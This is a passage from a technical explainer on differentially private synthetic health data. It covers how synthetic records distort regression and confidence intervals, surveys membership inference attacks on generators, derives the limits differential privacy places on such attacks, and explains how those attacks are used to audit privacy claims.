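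The smoothed histogram avoids false positives by adding the same amount to every cell. To make $m$ synthetic records, it draws from cells with probabilities proportional to

$$c_i + \frac{2m}{\varepsilon},$$

where $c_i$ is the real count in cell $i$. The addition makes both groups flatter but does not push them apart. It also hides real differences. The team tested this on body mass index in people with and without cardiovascular disease, using 24 bins per group, or 48 cells. For 500 synthetic records at epsilon 5, the method adds 200 to each cell, 9,600 in total, so about a third of the synthetic records are random filler. At epsilon 1 the share is 71 percent. The test detected the real difference reasonably often only with an epsilon of at least 5 and at least 500 synthetic records, drawn from 20,000 originals.

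Low rates of missed discoveries can be misleading. In simulated prostate cancer data with six columns, tests on synthetic records from Private-PGM and MWEM often found real differences more reliably than tests on the original records. The synthetic records contained no extra information, and the tests also reported differences where none existed. The same happened with the t-test, the median test and the chi-squared test.

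If a hospital needs only a few tests, it can run them privately on the real data. Montoya Perez and colleagues used a private Mann–Whitney test by Couch and colleagues as their benchmark. This test adds noise to the size of the smaller group and to the test statistic, and accounts for the noise when calculating the p-value. Its false positive rate stayed near 5 percent at every epsilon and sample size, and the Montoya Perez team concludes that it always outperformed testing synthetic data.

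### Regression coefficients and correlations

Many studies use regression to estimate how strongly one variable depends on others. Arnold, Neunhoeffer and Sternberg (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Differentially Private Generative Adversarial Networks for Social Science*, simulated 1,000 people whose outcome was the sum of four variables plus random error, so each of the four regression coefficients should be 1. They trained a GAN in three settings (without privacy, at epsilon 4 and at epsilon 1) and ran the regression on ten synthetic files from each.

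With only these five columns in the table, the GAN without privacy reproduced the correlations and came close on the coefficients, but not on the intercept. At epsilon 4, one of the four variables no longer correlated with the outcome, and two coefficients were far off. At epsilon 1, only two of the variables still correlated with the outcome, yet the coefficients were almost exactly right, slightly better than without privacy. Arnold and colleagues suspected luck. An analyst with only the synthetic file could not have known that the coefficients were accurate at epsilon 1 and inaccurate at epsilon 4.

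Adding 36 irrelevant columns made the private results much worse. The researchers plotted estimates of coefficients that should all be 1, on an axis that ran from −2 to 2 without privacy, from −20 to 20 at epsilon 4, and from −40 to 40 at epsilon 1. A general measure of fidelity would not have revealed this problem. The researchers also scored how well a classifier could tell synthetic rows from real ones, where zero means it could not. Going from no privacy to epsilon 1 raised this score from 0.10 to 0.18 for the small table, but only from 0.18 to 0.23 for the wide one.

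Arnold and Neunhoeffer's later test used 10,000 records with eight columns and an epsilon of 1. They drew ten training samples, trained ten GANs on each and generated ten files per GAN, for a total of 1,000 files. The regression coefficients differed from the true values by 120 percent on average. Setting every coefficient to zero would have given an error of 100 percent. The error against the training data's coefficients was 116 percent, so most of the error came from the GAN rather than sampling variation. Their coverage score of 0.89 is hard to interpret because it should be the share of 90 percent intervals that contained the true value, but they also define zero as the best score on every measure.

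Both GANs were simple, and Arnold and Neunhoeffer presented theirs as a baseline for others to beat.

### Correcting the standard error

The simplest remedy, proposed by Raab and colleagues in 2016, is to multiply the analyst's standard error by $\sqrt{1 + m/n}$, where $n$ is the number of original records and $m$ the number of synthetic ones. In the hospital example the factor is about 10, which gives a corrected standard error of 0.0225. This correction accounts for the sampling error but not the privacy noise, so a nominal 95 percent interval would contain the true rate about 86 percent of the time.

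The correction also assumes that the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the original data grows, so quadrupling the number of patients halves the error. Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption without differential privacy in *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*. They repeatedly drew 5,000 people from the Adult census table, made 5,000 synthetic records and calculated 95 percent intervals. Synthpop is a statistical package that models the columns one after another.

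| Generator and target | Coverage, uncorrected | Coverage, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Synthpop, mean age | 83.5% | 95.0% |
| Synthpop, effect of age on income | 70.5% | 87.0% |
| CTGAN, mean age | 12.2% | 13.2% |
| CTGAN, effect of age on income | 59.4% | 77.2% |

Averaged over all runs, the mean age in CTGAN's synthetic data was off by less than 2 percent, but it varied far too much from run to run. In a separate simulation with CTGAN's default settings, the error in mean age shrank in proportion to $n^{-0.03}$, where $n$ is the number of patients, so four times as many patients would reduce the error by about 4 percent. Decruyenaere and colleagues argue that this happens because training a neural generator balances bias against variance for a single overall criterion, and that balance can't be right for every statistic. They report that their conclusions also hold for DPGAN and PATE-GAN,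 and advise anyone who wants valid inference to use a parametric generator, one with a fixed statistical form.

### Combining several synthetic files

Another approach is to publish several synthetic files and use the differences between them to estimate the uncertainty. It comes from Donald Rubin's work on filling in missing data. The analyst runs the same analysis on each of $K$ files and averages the estimates. Let $\bar{w}$ be the average of the squared standard errors within the files, and $b$ the variance of the estimates between files. Arnold and Neunhoeffer give the total variance as

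$$u = \bar{w} + \left(1 + \frac{1}{K}\right) b.$$

This is the rule for missing data. *Noise-Aware Statistical Inference with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Räisä, Jälkö and colleagues, 2022) uses a variant for fully synthetic data that subtracts $\bar{w}$ instead of adding it, because the variation between files already includes the randomness from drawing their rows.

Suppose the small hospital publishes 100 files of 500 records each. The variance within a file is 0.0005. The variance between files should be 0.0014, of which 0.0009 comes from sampling error and privacy noise and 0.0005 from drawing the rows. The variant gives a variance of $1.01 \times 0.0014 - 0.0005$, or about 0.0009, and so the correct standard error of 0.030. The missing-data rule gives a standard error of 0.044, which is safe but makes confidence intervals about 45 percent too wide.

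The calculation works only if the variation between files reflects how wrong the generator might be. For each file, the hospital has to draw a new distribution from those plausible given the noisy measurements, then draw rows from it. If it instead generates all 100 files from one trained GAN, the files share that GAN's errors and differ only in which rows were sampled. The between-file variance is then about 0.0005, and the combined standard error falls back to about 0.002.

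Training a separate GAN for each file would show some of the variation, but every training run on the patients' data uses privacy budget. Räisä and colleagues tried the equivalent with Private-PGM by splitting the budget among independent runs. The intervals were too wide, and at epsilon 1 they were much wider than those from their own method.

The generator's model must also include the relationships that the analyst wants to study, or the intervals can be too narrow. Following a result by Xie and Meng, Arnold and Neunhoeffer suggest doubling the variance in such cases, which makes the intervals about 41 percent wider. This helps when the estimates are right on average and only their uncertainty is wrong, but it would not correct coefficients that are off by 120 percent.

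### Modelling the privacy noise

Räisä and colleagues' method, NAPSU-MQ, meets the conditions for combining files by including the privacy noise in the statistical model.

1. Choose a set of marginals and measure them with Gaussian noise of known variance $\sigma^2$.
2. Work out which distributions over patient records could plausibly have led to these noisy counts.
3. Draw one of these distributions at random, generate a synthetic file from it, and repeat for as many files as needed.
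4. Have the analyst run the analysis on each file and combine the results.

Only the first step uses the real data, so extra files cost no privacy. The second step relies on a formula for the noisy counts $\tilde{s}$ that would result from any candidate distribution $\theta$:

$$\tilde{s} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(n\mu(\theta),\; n\Sigma(\theta) + \sigma^2 I\big).$$

Here $\mu(\theta)$ contains the expected share of patients in each cell, $n\Sigma(\theta)$ is the ordinary sampling variance of the counts, and $\sigma^2 I$ is the variance of the privacy noise. For the hospital's single count of readmissions, the sampling variance is $500 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 125$ and the privacy variance is $10^2 = 100$. The total is 225, so the standard error is 15 patients out of 500, or 0.03.

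The team first tested NAPSU-MQ on 2,000 simulated records with three yes/no columns, fitting a logistic regression to the synthetic data. Private-PGM, PrivBayes and two other generators gave intervals that were too narrow even at epsilon 100, where there is hardly any privacy noise, because the analysis treated synthetic rows as real ones. NAPSU-MQ's intervals contained the true coefficients about as often as they should. Below epsilon 1, they became too narrow if the team left out either the multiple files or the model of the noise, but from epsilon 1 upwards the multiple files alone were enough.

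On ten columns of the Adult table, with 46,043 people, NAPSU-MQ was the only method tested whose intervals consistently contained the real data's coefficients at the intended rate. At epsilon 1, its intervals were not much wider than those from the real data. Small groups still caused problems because some synthetic files had no high earners of a particular race. This made the interval for that group's coefficient extremely wide, and one such file was enough to distort the combined result. The team fixed this by slightly adjusting the regression.

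NAPSU-MQ handles only columns with a limited number of values, and the chosen marginals must contain the information the analysis needs. It is also slow. On the Adult table, its most accurate version took up to ten hours, while Private-PGM took 15 seconds. *Noise-Calibrated Inference from Differentially Private Sufficient Statistics in Exponential Families* (2026) continues this work for the same broad family of statistical models.

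### Why a GAN's noise is harder to model

Noisy-marginal methods add noise once, to a list of counts, so anyone who knows the noise's variance can calculate how likely the noisy counts would be under a given patient population.

The noise in a private GAN also has a known variance, but training adds it at every step. Bie and colleagues' MNIST experiment used 450,000 steps, with 1.72 million random numbers at each. Each noisy step changes the discriminator, and through it the generator and the gradients at later steps. Clipping also discards part of each gradient, and how much depends on the record and the state of the network. Extending NAPSU-MQ's approach from marginals to a GAN would require the probability that training on a given population produces this generator. Calculating it would mean summing the probabilities of all the training runs that could have produced the generator, and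 there is no known formula for that sum.

Räisä and colleagues expect that making their method work without noisy counts will be much harder than extending it to other kinds of counts. They suggest starting from private training methods that are already Bayesian, which produce a range of plausible models instead of one. The difficulty comes more from the training procedure than from the neural network. GEM also uses a generator network, but it learns from marginals whose noise is as easy to describe as the noise in the marginals NAPSU-MQ uses.

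### Adjusting a neural generator for one analysis

Another option is to correct the synthetic records for a chosen statistic after training, without modelling the training itself. Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2024) do this in *Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models*. To correct average age, they generate about a million records, subtract their average age from that of the real patients, and add the difference to every synthetic age. For a regression coefficient, they shift each synthetic outcome to offset the gap between the generator's coefficient and the real one. The analyst then multiplies the usual standard error by $\sqrt{1 + m/n}$, where $m$ is the number of synthetic records and $n$ the number of real ones.

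In simulations without differential privacy, this correction restored the normal rate at which error falls as the original data grows. For CTGAN's estimate of mean age, the exponent rose from 0.01, which is almost no improvement, to 0.50. Coverage for the mean came close to 95 percent. Coverage for a regression coefficient also reached 95 percent with TVAE but stayed lower with CTGAN.

The team also drew samples of 500 patients from a large stroke trial, in which the risk of death was 0.9 percentage points lower with aspirin. The interval from uncorrected synthetic data did not contain this figure in 7 of the 15 repetitions they show. After the correction, all 15 intervals contained it.

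Whoever makes the data must know the analysis in advance, and each statistic needs its own correction. The method also uses exact figures from the real patients, which would break a differential privacy guarantee. Decruyenaere and colleagues leave a private version to future work. A hospital could add noise to the real average before making the shift and count this against its privacy budget. The margin of error would then be easy to calculate, but the hospital could get one at least as small by publishing the noisy average without a GAN.

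## Membership inference attacks and the limit that differential privacy sets

The noise that makes a researcher's estimates less certain also protects the patients. It most directly limits membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether the hospital used Mrs Jones's record. If the hospital built its synthetic data from a cohort of people with HIV, anyone who learns that she is in the cohort learns her diagnosis. The attacker may need to know only her age, sex and other ordinary details.

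*Synth-MIA* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an insurer that checks new applicants against a hospital's public synthetic cancer data. *LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2017), the first study of these attacks on generative models, describes a face generator trained on a database of criminals, where identifying someone as a member reveals that they have a criminal record. It adds that the same attack could benefit the public, because a regulator could use it to gather evidence that a company trained a model on personal data without a legal basis.

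### The attacker's game

Researchers define the attack as a game. In the version from Ward, Wang and Cheng's *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks* (2025), with the hospital as one player:

1. The hospital draws a training set from a population, trains a generator on it and makes a synthetic file.
2. It flips a coin. On heads it picks a record from the training set, and on tails it picks the record of someone else from the same population.
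3. It shows this record to the attacker, who also has whatever access the test allows.
4. The attacker answers "in" or "out" and wins if the answer is right.

In nearly every attack, the attacker gives the record a score and answers "in" if the score is above a threshold. The *true positive rate* is the share of members who get the answer "in", and the *false positive rate* is the share of outsiders who do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The AUC covers all thresholds at once and is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random outsider.

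The true positive rate at a low false positive rate is often a better measure of harm than the AUC. An attacker who can identify 5 percent of an HIV cohort with hardly any mistakes has exposed those people, even if the rest remain hidden.

### What the attacker can see

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *GAN-Leaks*, sorted attacks on GANs by how much of the model the attacker can reach. With one of their categories merged and reference data added, the main levels are:

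| Access | What the attacker has |
|---|---|
| synthetic file only | the published records, perhaps with a reference sample of other people from the same population |
| queryable generator | as many synthetic records as the attacker wants, sometimes of a chosen kind |
| generator's parameters | the network itself, so the attacker can search for the input that comes closest to reproducing a given record |
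| whole GAN | the discriminator as well |

An attacker who has only the synthetic file may still know how the generator was trained, for example that the hospital used CTGAN with default settings, and can then train copies of the generator.

Researchers disagree about which attacker to plan for. Ward, Wang and Cheng argue for assuming an attacker who has only the synthetic file and a reference sample, because a hospital can keep everything else private. But Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, argue that many data holders no longer do this. Between about 2018 and 2022, providers typically made one synthetic file and discarded the model, but newer products let customers query the model and generate unlimited data. It is also hard for a hospital to keep its method secret when researchers need to know how it made the data to interpret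 their results.

### How attacks recognise a training record

A discriminator that overfits scores its training records higher than other real records, and the LOGAN attack exploits this. The attacker scores all candidate records with the discriminator, sorts them from highest to lowest and labels the top $n$ as members, where $n$ is the size of the training set.

Hayes and colleagues trained an image GAN without privacy protection on a random tenth of 13,233 photographs of faces. After 250 passes through the training set, every record the attack named was a member, while random guessing would have been right 10 percent of the time. The attack was also perfect on small photographs of objects after 400 passes. A GAN of a different design leaked much less on the object photographs, where 19 percent of the records the attack named were members. The attack requires no training. *Assessing the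 Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music* (2025) adds that a discriminator may reveal members even when the generator has not overfitted.

An attacker without access to the discriminator can query the generator, train a new GAN on its output and use the new GAN's discriminator instead. Of the images this attack identified as training data, 40 percent of the faces and 37 percent of the objects were correct. Hayes and colleagues estimated that the attack would take about 42 minutes of computing and that the queries would cost $2,352 at the prices Google then charged.

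Another family of attacks looks for near copies. The basic attack in GAN-Leaks scores a record by its distance to the closest synthetic record, and a small distance suggests membership. The closest record matters more than the typical one. When Hayes and colleagues used the average distance to many generated images, they did no better than guessing. Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019), in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models*, instead counted how many generated samples fall close to the record. In their tests on images, GANs leaked less than variational autoencoders, the family that includes TVAE.

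Distance alone is an unreliable sign of membership when some kinds of patient are common. A 70-year-old with high blood pressure will have a close match in almost any hospital's synthetic data, whether or not the hospital used that patient's record. Chen and colleagues therefore adjusted each score using a second, reference generator, which improved the attack in all their tests.

DOMIAS, which van Breugel and colleagues published in 2023, makes a similar correction with densities. It scores a record $x$ by

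$$\frac{p_S(x)}{p_R(x)},$$

where $p_S$ is the estimated density of synthetic records around $x$ and $p_R$ is the density of reference records there. If patients like the 70-year-old make up 3 percent of both files, the ratio is 1 and there is no sign of membership. If patients like Mrs Jones make up 0.002 percent of the population but 0.02 percent of the synthetic file, the ratio is 10. The likeliest explanation is that the generator saw her record or one very like it.

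Attacks that use *shadow models* take more work. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, used them to target chosen individuals. The attacker trains many generators on reference data, half of them with Mrs Jones's record added, and draws synthetic files from each. The attacker then trains a classifier to tell the two groups of files apart and applies it to the hospital's file. This attack can detect any effect her record has on the output, even when no synthetic record closely resembles hers. *Measuring Privacy Risks and Tradeoffs in Financial Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) uses a variant to test several generators, including DP-CTGAN. The variant targets a training record with a deliberately wrong label and is scored by the classifier's accuracy on 100 synthetic files of 1,000 records each.

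The drawback is the amount of computation, since every new target needs its own set of models. An attacker who trained 100 generators for each of 1,000 people would have to train about 100,000 generators. The attacker must also know which method the hospital used.

### Local likelihood attacks

Ward, Wang and Cheng object that DOMIAS asks the wrong question. A high density ratio means that the synthetic data is too dense around Mrs Jones, but not that her record caused it. Their attack, Gen-LRA, tries to measure her influence. It estimates the population's density from the reference sample, adds her record to the sample, and checks whether the synthetic records nearest to her have become more probable. The score is

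$$\sum_{s \in S_k(x)} \big[\log \hat{p}_{R \cup \{x\}}(s) - \log \hat{p}_R(s)\big],$$

where $S_k(x)$ contains the $k$ synthetic records closest to $x$, usually ten. The score is high when several synthetic records lie close to her in a region where the population has few people.

Ward, Wang and Cheng used a simulation with 500 training records and 40 columns to show when the extra neighbours help. They made half of the synthetic records by adding noise to training records. When the noise was small, the synthetic records were nearly copies, and the distance attack and DOMIAS matched Gen-LRA's AUC. With more noise, a member could be identified only from several synthetic records together, and Gen-LRA was clearly better. With even more noise, every attack failed.

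They then ran nine attacks on 1,525 synthetic files from 35 datasets and nine generators. Gen-LRA had the highest AUC in 38.6 percent of cases, more than twice the share of any other attack. But the leaks were mostly small. Even in the 100 files where Gen-LRA did best, its average AUC was 0.589. PATE-GAN at epsilon 1 leaked least, with an AUC of about 0.518, but it produced the least useful data. Classifiers trained on its records had an average AUC of only about 0.59 on real records.

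### No attack always wins

The other 2025 comparisons make it harder to name a best attack. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models*, tested eight attacks on nine generators and 57 datasets, with five runs of each combination. The most successful attack, which counts how many of a record's nearest neighbours are synthetic and how many come from the reference sample, had the highest AUC in only 16.2 percent of the 2,565 cases. Gen-LRA, developed by some of the same researchers, ranked behind four other attacks on average, so its lead in the earlier comparison depended on the set-up.

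In one example with a diffusion model, many pairs of attacks disagreed about 20 to 40 percent of the records. Whether a particular patient is exposed can therefore depend on which attack is used. Averaging the scores of several attacks, or letting them vote, was steadier than relying on one. A randomly chosen combination beat a randomly chosen single attack in 90.6 percent of cases, though a combination was seldom the best method for a given file.

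Synth-MIA responds to this disagreement by running many attacks and reporting the highest score that any of them reaches. The averages over 48 datasets include:

| Generator | Highest AUC | True positives at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| PATE-GAN, epsilon 1 | 0.536 | 3.8% |
| CTGAN | 0.544 | 3.9% |
| TVAE | 0.551 | 4.4% |
| TabSyn (diffusion) | 0.569 | 5.8% |
| RealTabFormer (transformer) | 0.594 | 7.2% |

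Picking the best of many attacks after seeing the results inflates these scores. Each score contains some chance error, so the highest would usually exceed 0.5 even if a generator leaked nothing. The ranking of the generators is more informative than the scores themselves, and it broadly follows the quality of their data. TabSyn and RealTabFormer usually produced the best records and also leaked the most.

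Ward and colleagues found slightly more leakage from small training sets, with a correlation of −0.24 between size and AUC. The effect is clearer in very small tables. In *Risk In Context*, Byun, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained generators on 32 to 128 rows. The highest AUC against TVAE fell from 0.668 with 32 rows to 0.587 with 128. SMOTE, an older technique that creates records by interpolating between real ones, leaked the most, with an AUC of about 0.83 at every size.

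A more common privacy check, which takes less work than running attacks, tests whether synthetic records lie closer to the training data than to other real data. In Synth-MIA, the check's results had a correlation of only 0.225 with the success of the attacks, so a hospital learns little about the risk of membership inference from passing it.

### Deriving the limit

These studies measure the success of known attacks. Differential privacy limits the success of every attack, including those not yet invented, and the limit can be derived from the definition in a few lines.

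Let $D$ be the hospital's data with Mrs Jones's record and $D'$ the same data without it. Whatever method the attacker uses, some outputs lead to the answer "in" and the rest lead to "out". Let $S$ be the set of outputs that lead to "in". If the hospital used her record, the attacker answers "in" with probability $\Pr[M(D) \in S]$, which is the true positive rate (TPR). If the hospital did not, the probability is $\Pr[M(D') \in S]$, the false positive rate (FPR). The definition of differential privacy holds for every set $S$, so

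$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta.$$

With a negligible delta and a false positive rate of 1 percent, the true positive rate is at most 2.7 percent at epsilon 1 and 20 percent at epsilon 3. At epsilon 10 the right-hand side is about 220, which is no limit at all on a probability. Applying the definition to the outputs that lead to "out" gives a second inequality,

$$1 - \text{FPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}(1 - \text{TPR}) + \delta,$$

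but at epsilon 10 this only keeps the true positive rate below 99.995 percent.

The same two inequalities limit the attacker's accuracy when a fair coin decides whether the hospital uses her record. Accuracy is then the average of TPR and $1 - \text{FPR}$. Adding the inequalities and rearranging gives

$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon} + \delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1},$$

which is 73 percent at epsilon 1, 95 percent at epsilon 3 and 99.995 percent at epsilon 10.

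Assuming a 50 percent chance that a person is in the file favors the attacker, since most people are not in most files. Suppose an attacker checks 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are in the HIV cohort, and the attack reaches the limit for epsilon 1 at a false positive rate of 1 percent. It flags about 27 members and 990 outsiders. A flagged person then has a 2.7 percent chance of being in the cohort, up from 1 percent before the attack. At epsilon 10, the limit would allow that chance to rise from 1 percent to more than 99 percent.

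Because post-processing preserves differential privacy, the limit covers attacks on the synthetic file and on any network the hospital is allowed to publish, but not attacks on networks it must keep secret, such as GS-WGAN's discriminators.

### Exposed outliers

A membership inference attack can do little better than guessing on average and still identify some people with certainty. Suppose a generator copies the records of 20 unusual patients and reveals nothing about the other 980 in its training set. An attack that recognises the copies with certainty and guesses otherwise can identify all 20 patients without a false positive, but its AUC is only 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

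Membership inference attacks are most likely to succeed against unusual patients. If Mrs Jones is one of 5,000 similar patients, the generator would produce much the same records without her. But if she is 102 years old and has a rare disease, her record may be the only one that could have taught the generator that such patients exist. Stadler and colleagues found that when synthetic data was generated without differential privacy, an attacker could infer with high confidence that outliers were in the training data. Ward, Wang and Cheng cite two further cases, in which TVAE overfitted to a minority class in a medical dataset and the diffusion model TabDDPM copied many records from certain demographic groups in the Adult census table.

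Differential privacy sets the same limit on membership inference for every person because its definition covers every possible record. Stadler and colleagues found that private generators protected outliers, apart from some failures they traced to faulty implementations, but made the synthetic data significantly less useful. Both effects come from limiting how much the output depends on any one record. If the output barely depends on a patient's record, researchers cannot learn much from it about a disease that only that patient has.

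### Why attacks usually fall short of the limit

Hayes and colleagues attacked a differentially private GAN through its discriminator. At an epsilon of 1.5, their attack did no better than guessing. The differential privacy limit at that epsilon would have allowed 82 percent accuracy if each record were equally likely to be in or out of the training data. At an epsilon of 28.3, the attack reached 85 percent accuracy. The generated images were very poor at any epsilon below 10, so the network may have protected people partly by learning little about them.

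Most attackers also know and see much less than the limit allows for. The limit holds even if the attacker knows every other record in the data. For a DPGAN, it is calculated as if the attacker sees the noisy gradient from each training step, but someone who downloads the synthetic file sees only samples from the final generator. The limit must also hold for the most revealing possible record, which few real patients resemble.

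Part of the gap comes from describing a mechanism by a single epsilon and delta. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, use the whole *trade-off curve* instead, which gives the best possible true positive rate for every false positive rate. For one Gaussian release with noise multiplier $\sigma$, the curve is

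$$\text{TPR} = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR}) + 1/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below $t$. With a delta of 1 in 100,000, the two descriptions of the same noise compare as follows:

| Epsilon | True positives at 1% false positives: limit from epsilon | Exact curve | Accuracy on a fair coin: limit from epsilon | Exact curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
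| 1 | 2.7% | 2.0% | 73% | 55% |
| 3 | 20% | 5.4% | 95% | 64% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 37% | 99.995% | 84% |

An epsilon of 10 therefore gives more protection than the simple inequality suggests, at least with Gaussian noise. The protection is still weak, since an attacker might identify more than a third of the members while wrongly flagging 1 percent of outsiders as members. Modern accountants can calculate such curves for DP-SGD too, but nobody can recover the curve from a published epsilon alone. Kulynych and colleagues note that in earlier work, attackers with the full knowledge that the theory assumes came close to these tighter limits. A failed attack by someone with only the synthetic file is thus little evidence of what a better-informed attacker could do.

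In Synth-MIA, attacks on PATE-GAN with epsilon set to 1 seem to break the limit. On the ten datasets where they worked best, their average true positive rate was 19 percent at a false positive rate of zero, where a correct guarantee would allow almost no true positives. But the study held back only a tenth of each dataset as outsiders, which is 50 people for a table of 500 rows. Zero false positives among 50 people are compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to about 6 percent, and at that rate epsilon 1 allows a true positive rate of 16 percent. Selecting the best attack and the ten worst datasets also raises the reported figure. Faulty software could also explain the result, and the right explanation cannot be determined from these numbers.

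### From membership to identities and whole records

Patients may worry less about membership than about somebody singling them out, inferring a diagnosis or rebuilding their record. Kulynych and colleagues proved that one bound covers all three:

$$\text{success} \le 1 - f(\text{baseline}).$$

The trade-off curve $f$ for membership gives the lowest possible share of members, $f(a)$, that a membership attack misses at a false positive rate of $a$, so $1 - f(a)$ is the highest possible true positive rate. The same curve bounds the success of any of these attacks. If $b$ is the *baseline*, the attacker's best chance of success without the published output, then the chance of success with the output is at most $1 - f(b)$.

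The substitution works because a guess about Mrs Jones made from data without her record can be right only by luck, just as a false positive occurs when her record is absent. Differential privacy limits how much more often the guess can be right when the data include her record. The proof assumes an attacker who knows every other record and has some idea of what hers might contain, so the bound also holds for anyone who knows less.

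The more an attacker has to guess, the stronger the protection. With the Gaussian release at an epsilon of 10, an attacker who has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a detailed record can use the output to raise that chance to at most 0.3 percent. For an attacker who wants to know a yes/no fact and starts at 50 percent, the general bound allows 98 percent. This helps explain why the same epsilon can stop reconstruction in practice but guarantee little about a single sensitive attribute.

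A better method of converting a privacy guarantee into attack risk can lower the estimated maximum risk of a release without changing the noise. The state-level data from the 2020 US census has an epsilon of 10.6. A standard analysis implies that releasing it could raise an attacker's chance of success by more than 99 percentage points. A more careful method reduces this maximum to 73 points, and Kulynych and colleagues' later method reduces it to 52. SYNTHIA, a European project on synthetic health data, describes this work in *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data* and gives another example, in which the maximum risk falls from 99 percent to 26 percent.

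A data holder can also use the tighter bound to add less noise. Kulynych and colleagues trained a language model to classify the sentiment of short texts, allowing an attacker's chance of reconstructing a record to rise by at most 15 percentage points. The classifier's accuracy was 52 percent when they set the noise with the older analysis and 70 percent when they used their own. They did not test GANs, but the bound applies to any generator whose trade-off curve is known.

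The result depends on a sensible baseline for what the attacker already knows. To guess a patient's HIV status, one attacker might use the prevalence in the general population, while another might use public information about that patient. If the hospital assumes an attacker who knows only the prevalence, but the real one knows more, it will understate the risk.

### What a group reveals about its members

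Differential privacy does not hide facts about a group, and these can also be sensitive. Suppose 1,000 of the hospital's patients take a certain drug, 300 of them have HIV, and the synthetic file reproduces this 30 percent rate. A colleague who knows that Mrs Jones takes the drug now thinks her chance of having HIV is 30 percent, rather than the one in a thousand he had assumed. Without her record the rate would have been at least 299 in 999, or 29.9 percent, so the colleague would have drawn the same conclusion if she had refused to take part.

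Learning that 30 percent of patients on a drug have HIV can harm Mrs Jones, who takes it, as much as a successful membership attack. But a hospital that hid this rate would also hide it from researchers, who may be studying the link between the drug and HIV. In Kulynych and colleagues' analysis, the attacker already knows all the other records, so the group's rate is part of the baseline. Guessing that a patient on the drug does not have HIV is right 70 percent of the time. For a Gaussian release with an epsilon of 1, what the output reveals about Mrs Jones's own record can raise this to at most 79 percent. The bound does not limit what the attacker learned from the group's rate to reach 70 percent.

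Tests of membership attacks can confuse recognizing individual training records with recognizing the group they come from. In one experiment, Hayes and colleagues trained a GAN on retina images from people with moderate to severe diabetic eye disease, about a fifth of a collection of 88,702 images. An attacker with access to the discriminator identified the training images with 95 percent accuracy, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But the remaining images came from people with mild disease or none, so the discriminator could have scored well by learning what a diseased retina looks like, without memorizing any particular image. The same problem affects their test of the private GAN, which they trained on photographs of the ten people who appear most often in the face collection. The 2025 benchmarks avoid this problem by splitting the data randomly, so that members and outsiders come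 from the same population.

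## Using attacks to check a privacy claim

Differential privacy is proved for an algorithm, but the program a hospital runs may contain mistakes. Membership inference attacks can expose them. If an attack succeeds more often than the stated epsilon allows, the privacy claim is false. Researchers call this test an *audit*, and Ponomareva and colleagues describe it as crucial to have in place before anyone uses or shares private synthetic data.

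### From error rates to epsilon

One training run gives the attacker only one guess, so an auditor has to train the generator many times.

1. Choose a table and one extra record, the target.
2. Train the generator many times on the table with the target and many times without it, always at the claimed epsilon.
3. Use some of the outputs to prepare the attack and fix its threshold.
4. Run the attack on the rest. Count the false positives (it answers "in" when the target was absent) and the false negatives (it answers "out" when the target was present).
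5. Work out how high the two true error rates could plausibly be, and convert these upper bounds to epsilon.

The auditor can invent the table, so an audit need not involve any patient's data.

Step 5 allows for luck. Suppose the attack makes 15 false positives in 500 runs without the target and 80 false negatives in 500 runs with it. The observed rates are 3 and 16 percent, but the upper ends of the 95 percent confidence intervals are about 5 and 20 percent. Rearranging the two inequalities that limit any attack gives the *empirical epsilon*:

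$$\varepsilon_{\text{emp}} = \max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\overline{\text{FNR}}-\delta}{\overline{\text{FPR}}},\;\ln\frac{1-\overline{\text{FPR}}-\delta}{\overline{\text{FNR}}},\;0\right\}.$$

The bars mark upper bounds on the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR). With a negligible delta, the first term is $\ln(0.80/0.05)$, or about 2.8, and the second is $\ln(0.95/0.20)$, or about 1.6. The empirical epsilon is the larger value, about 2.8, which refutes a claim of epsilon 1. At epsilon 1, an attack with a false positive rate of 5 percent could detect the target at most 13.6 percent of the time, but this attack detects it at least 80 percent of the time.

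A low empirical epsilon does not prove that a program is private, because it is a lower bound. An attacker who guesses by flipping a coin has error rates of 50 percent, so the formula gives zero even if the program published the original records unchanged. A result of zero may mean that the program is private, that the attack is weak or that the auditor chose an uninformative table.

The number of runs also limits how large an empirical epsilon an audit can find. With 400 test runs of each kind and no errors, the upper bounds on the error rates are still about 0.9 percent, so the empirical epsilon cannot exceed 4.7. Even a perfect attack would need about 81,000 runs of each kind to refute a claim of epsilon 10 with this formula.

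If the program uses Gaussian noise, the auditor can do much better by comparing the error rates with the exact trade-off curve. The curve depends on one number, $\mu$, which for a single Gaussian release is $1/\sigma$. The error rates give a lower bound on it:

$$\mu_{\text{emp}} = \Phi^{-1}(1-\overline{\text{FPR}}) - \Phi^{-1}(\overline{\text{FNR}}).$$

For error bounds of 5 and 20 percent, this is $1.64 + 0.84$, or about 2.5. At a delta of 1 in 100,000, that corresponds to an epsilon of about 13 instead of 2.8. With this method, 22 error-free runs of each kind are enough to reach an epsilon of 10.

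### Six versions of PATE-GAN

Ganev and colleagues could not reproduce PATE-GAN's published accuracy. They also audited the six public versions of its code. Some of the method's inventors wrote three of these versions. Two of the six belong to software libraries that each had more than 4,500 downloads a month.

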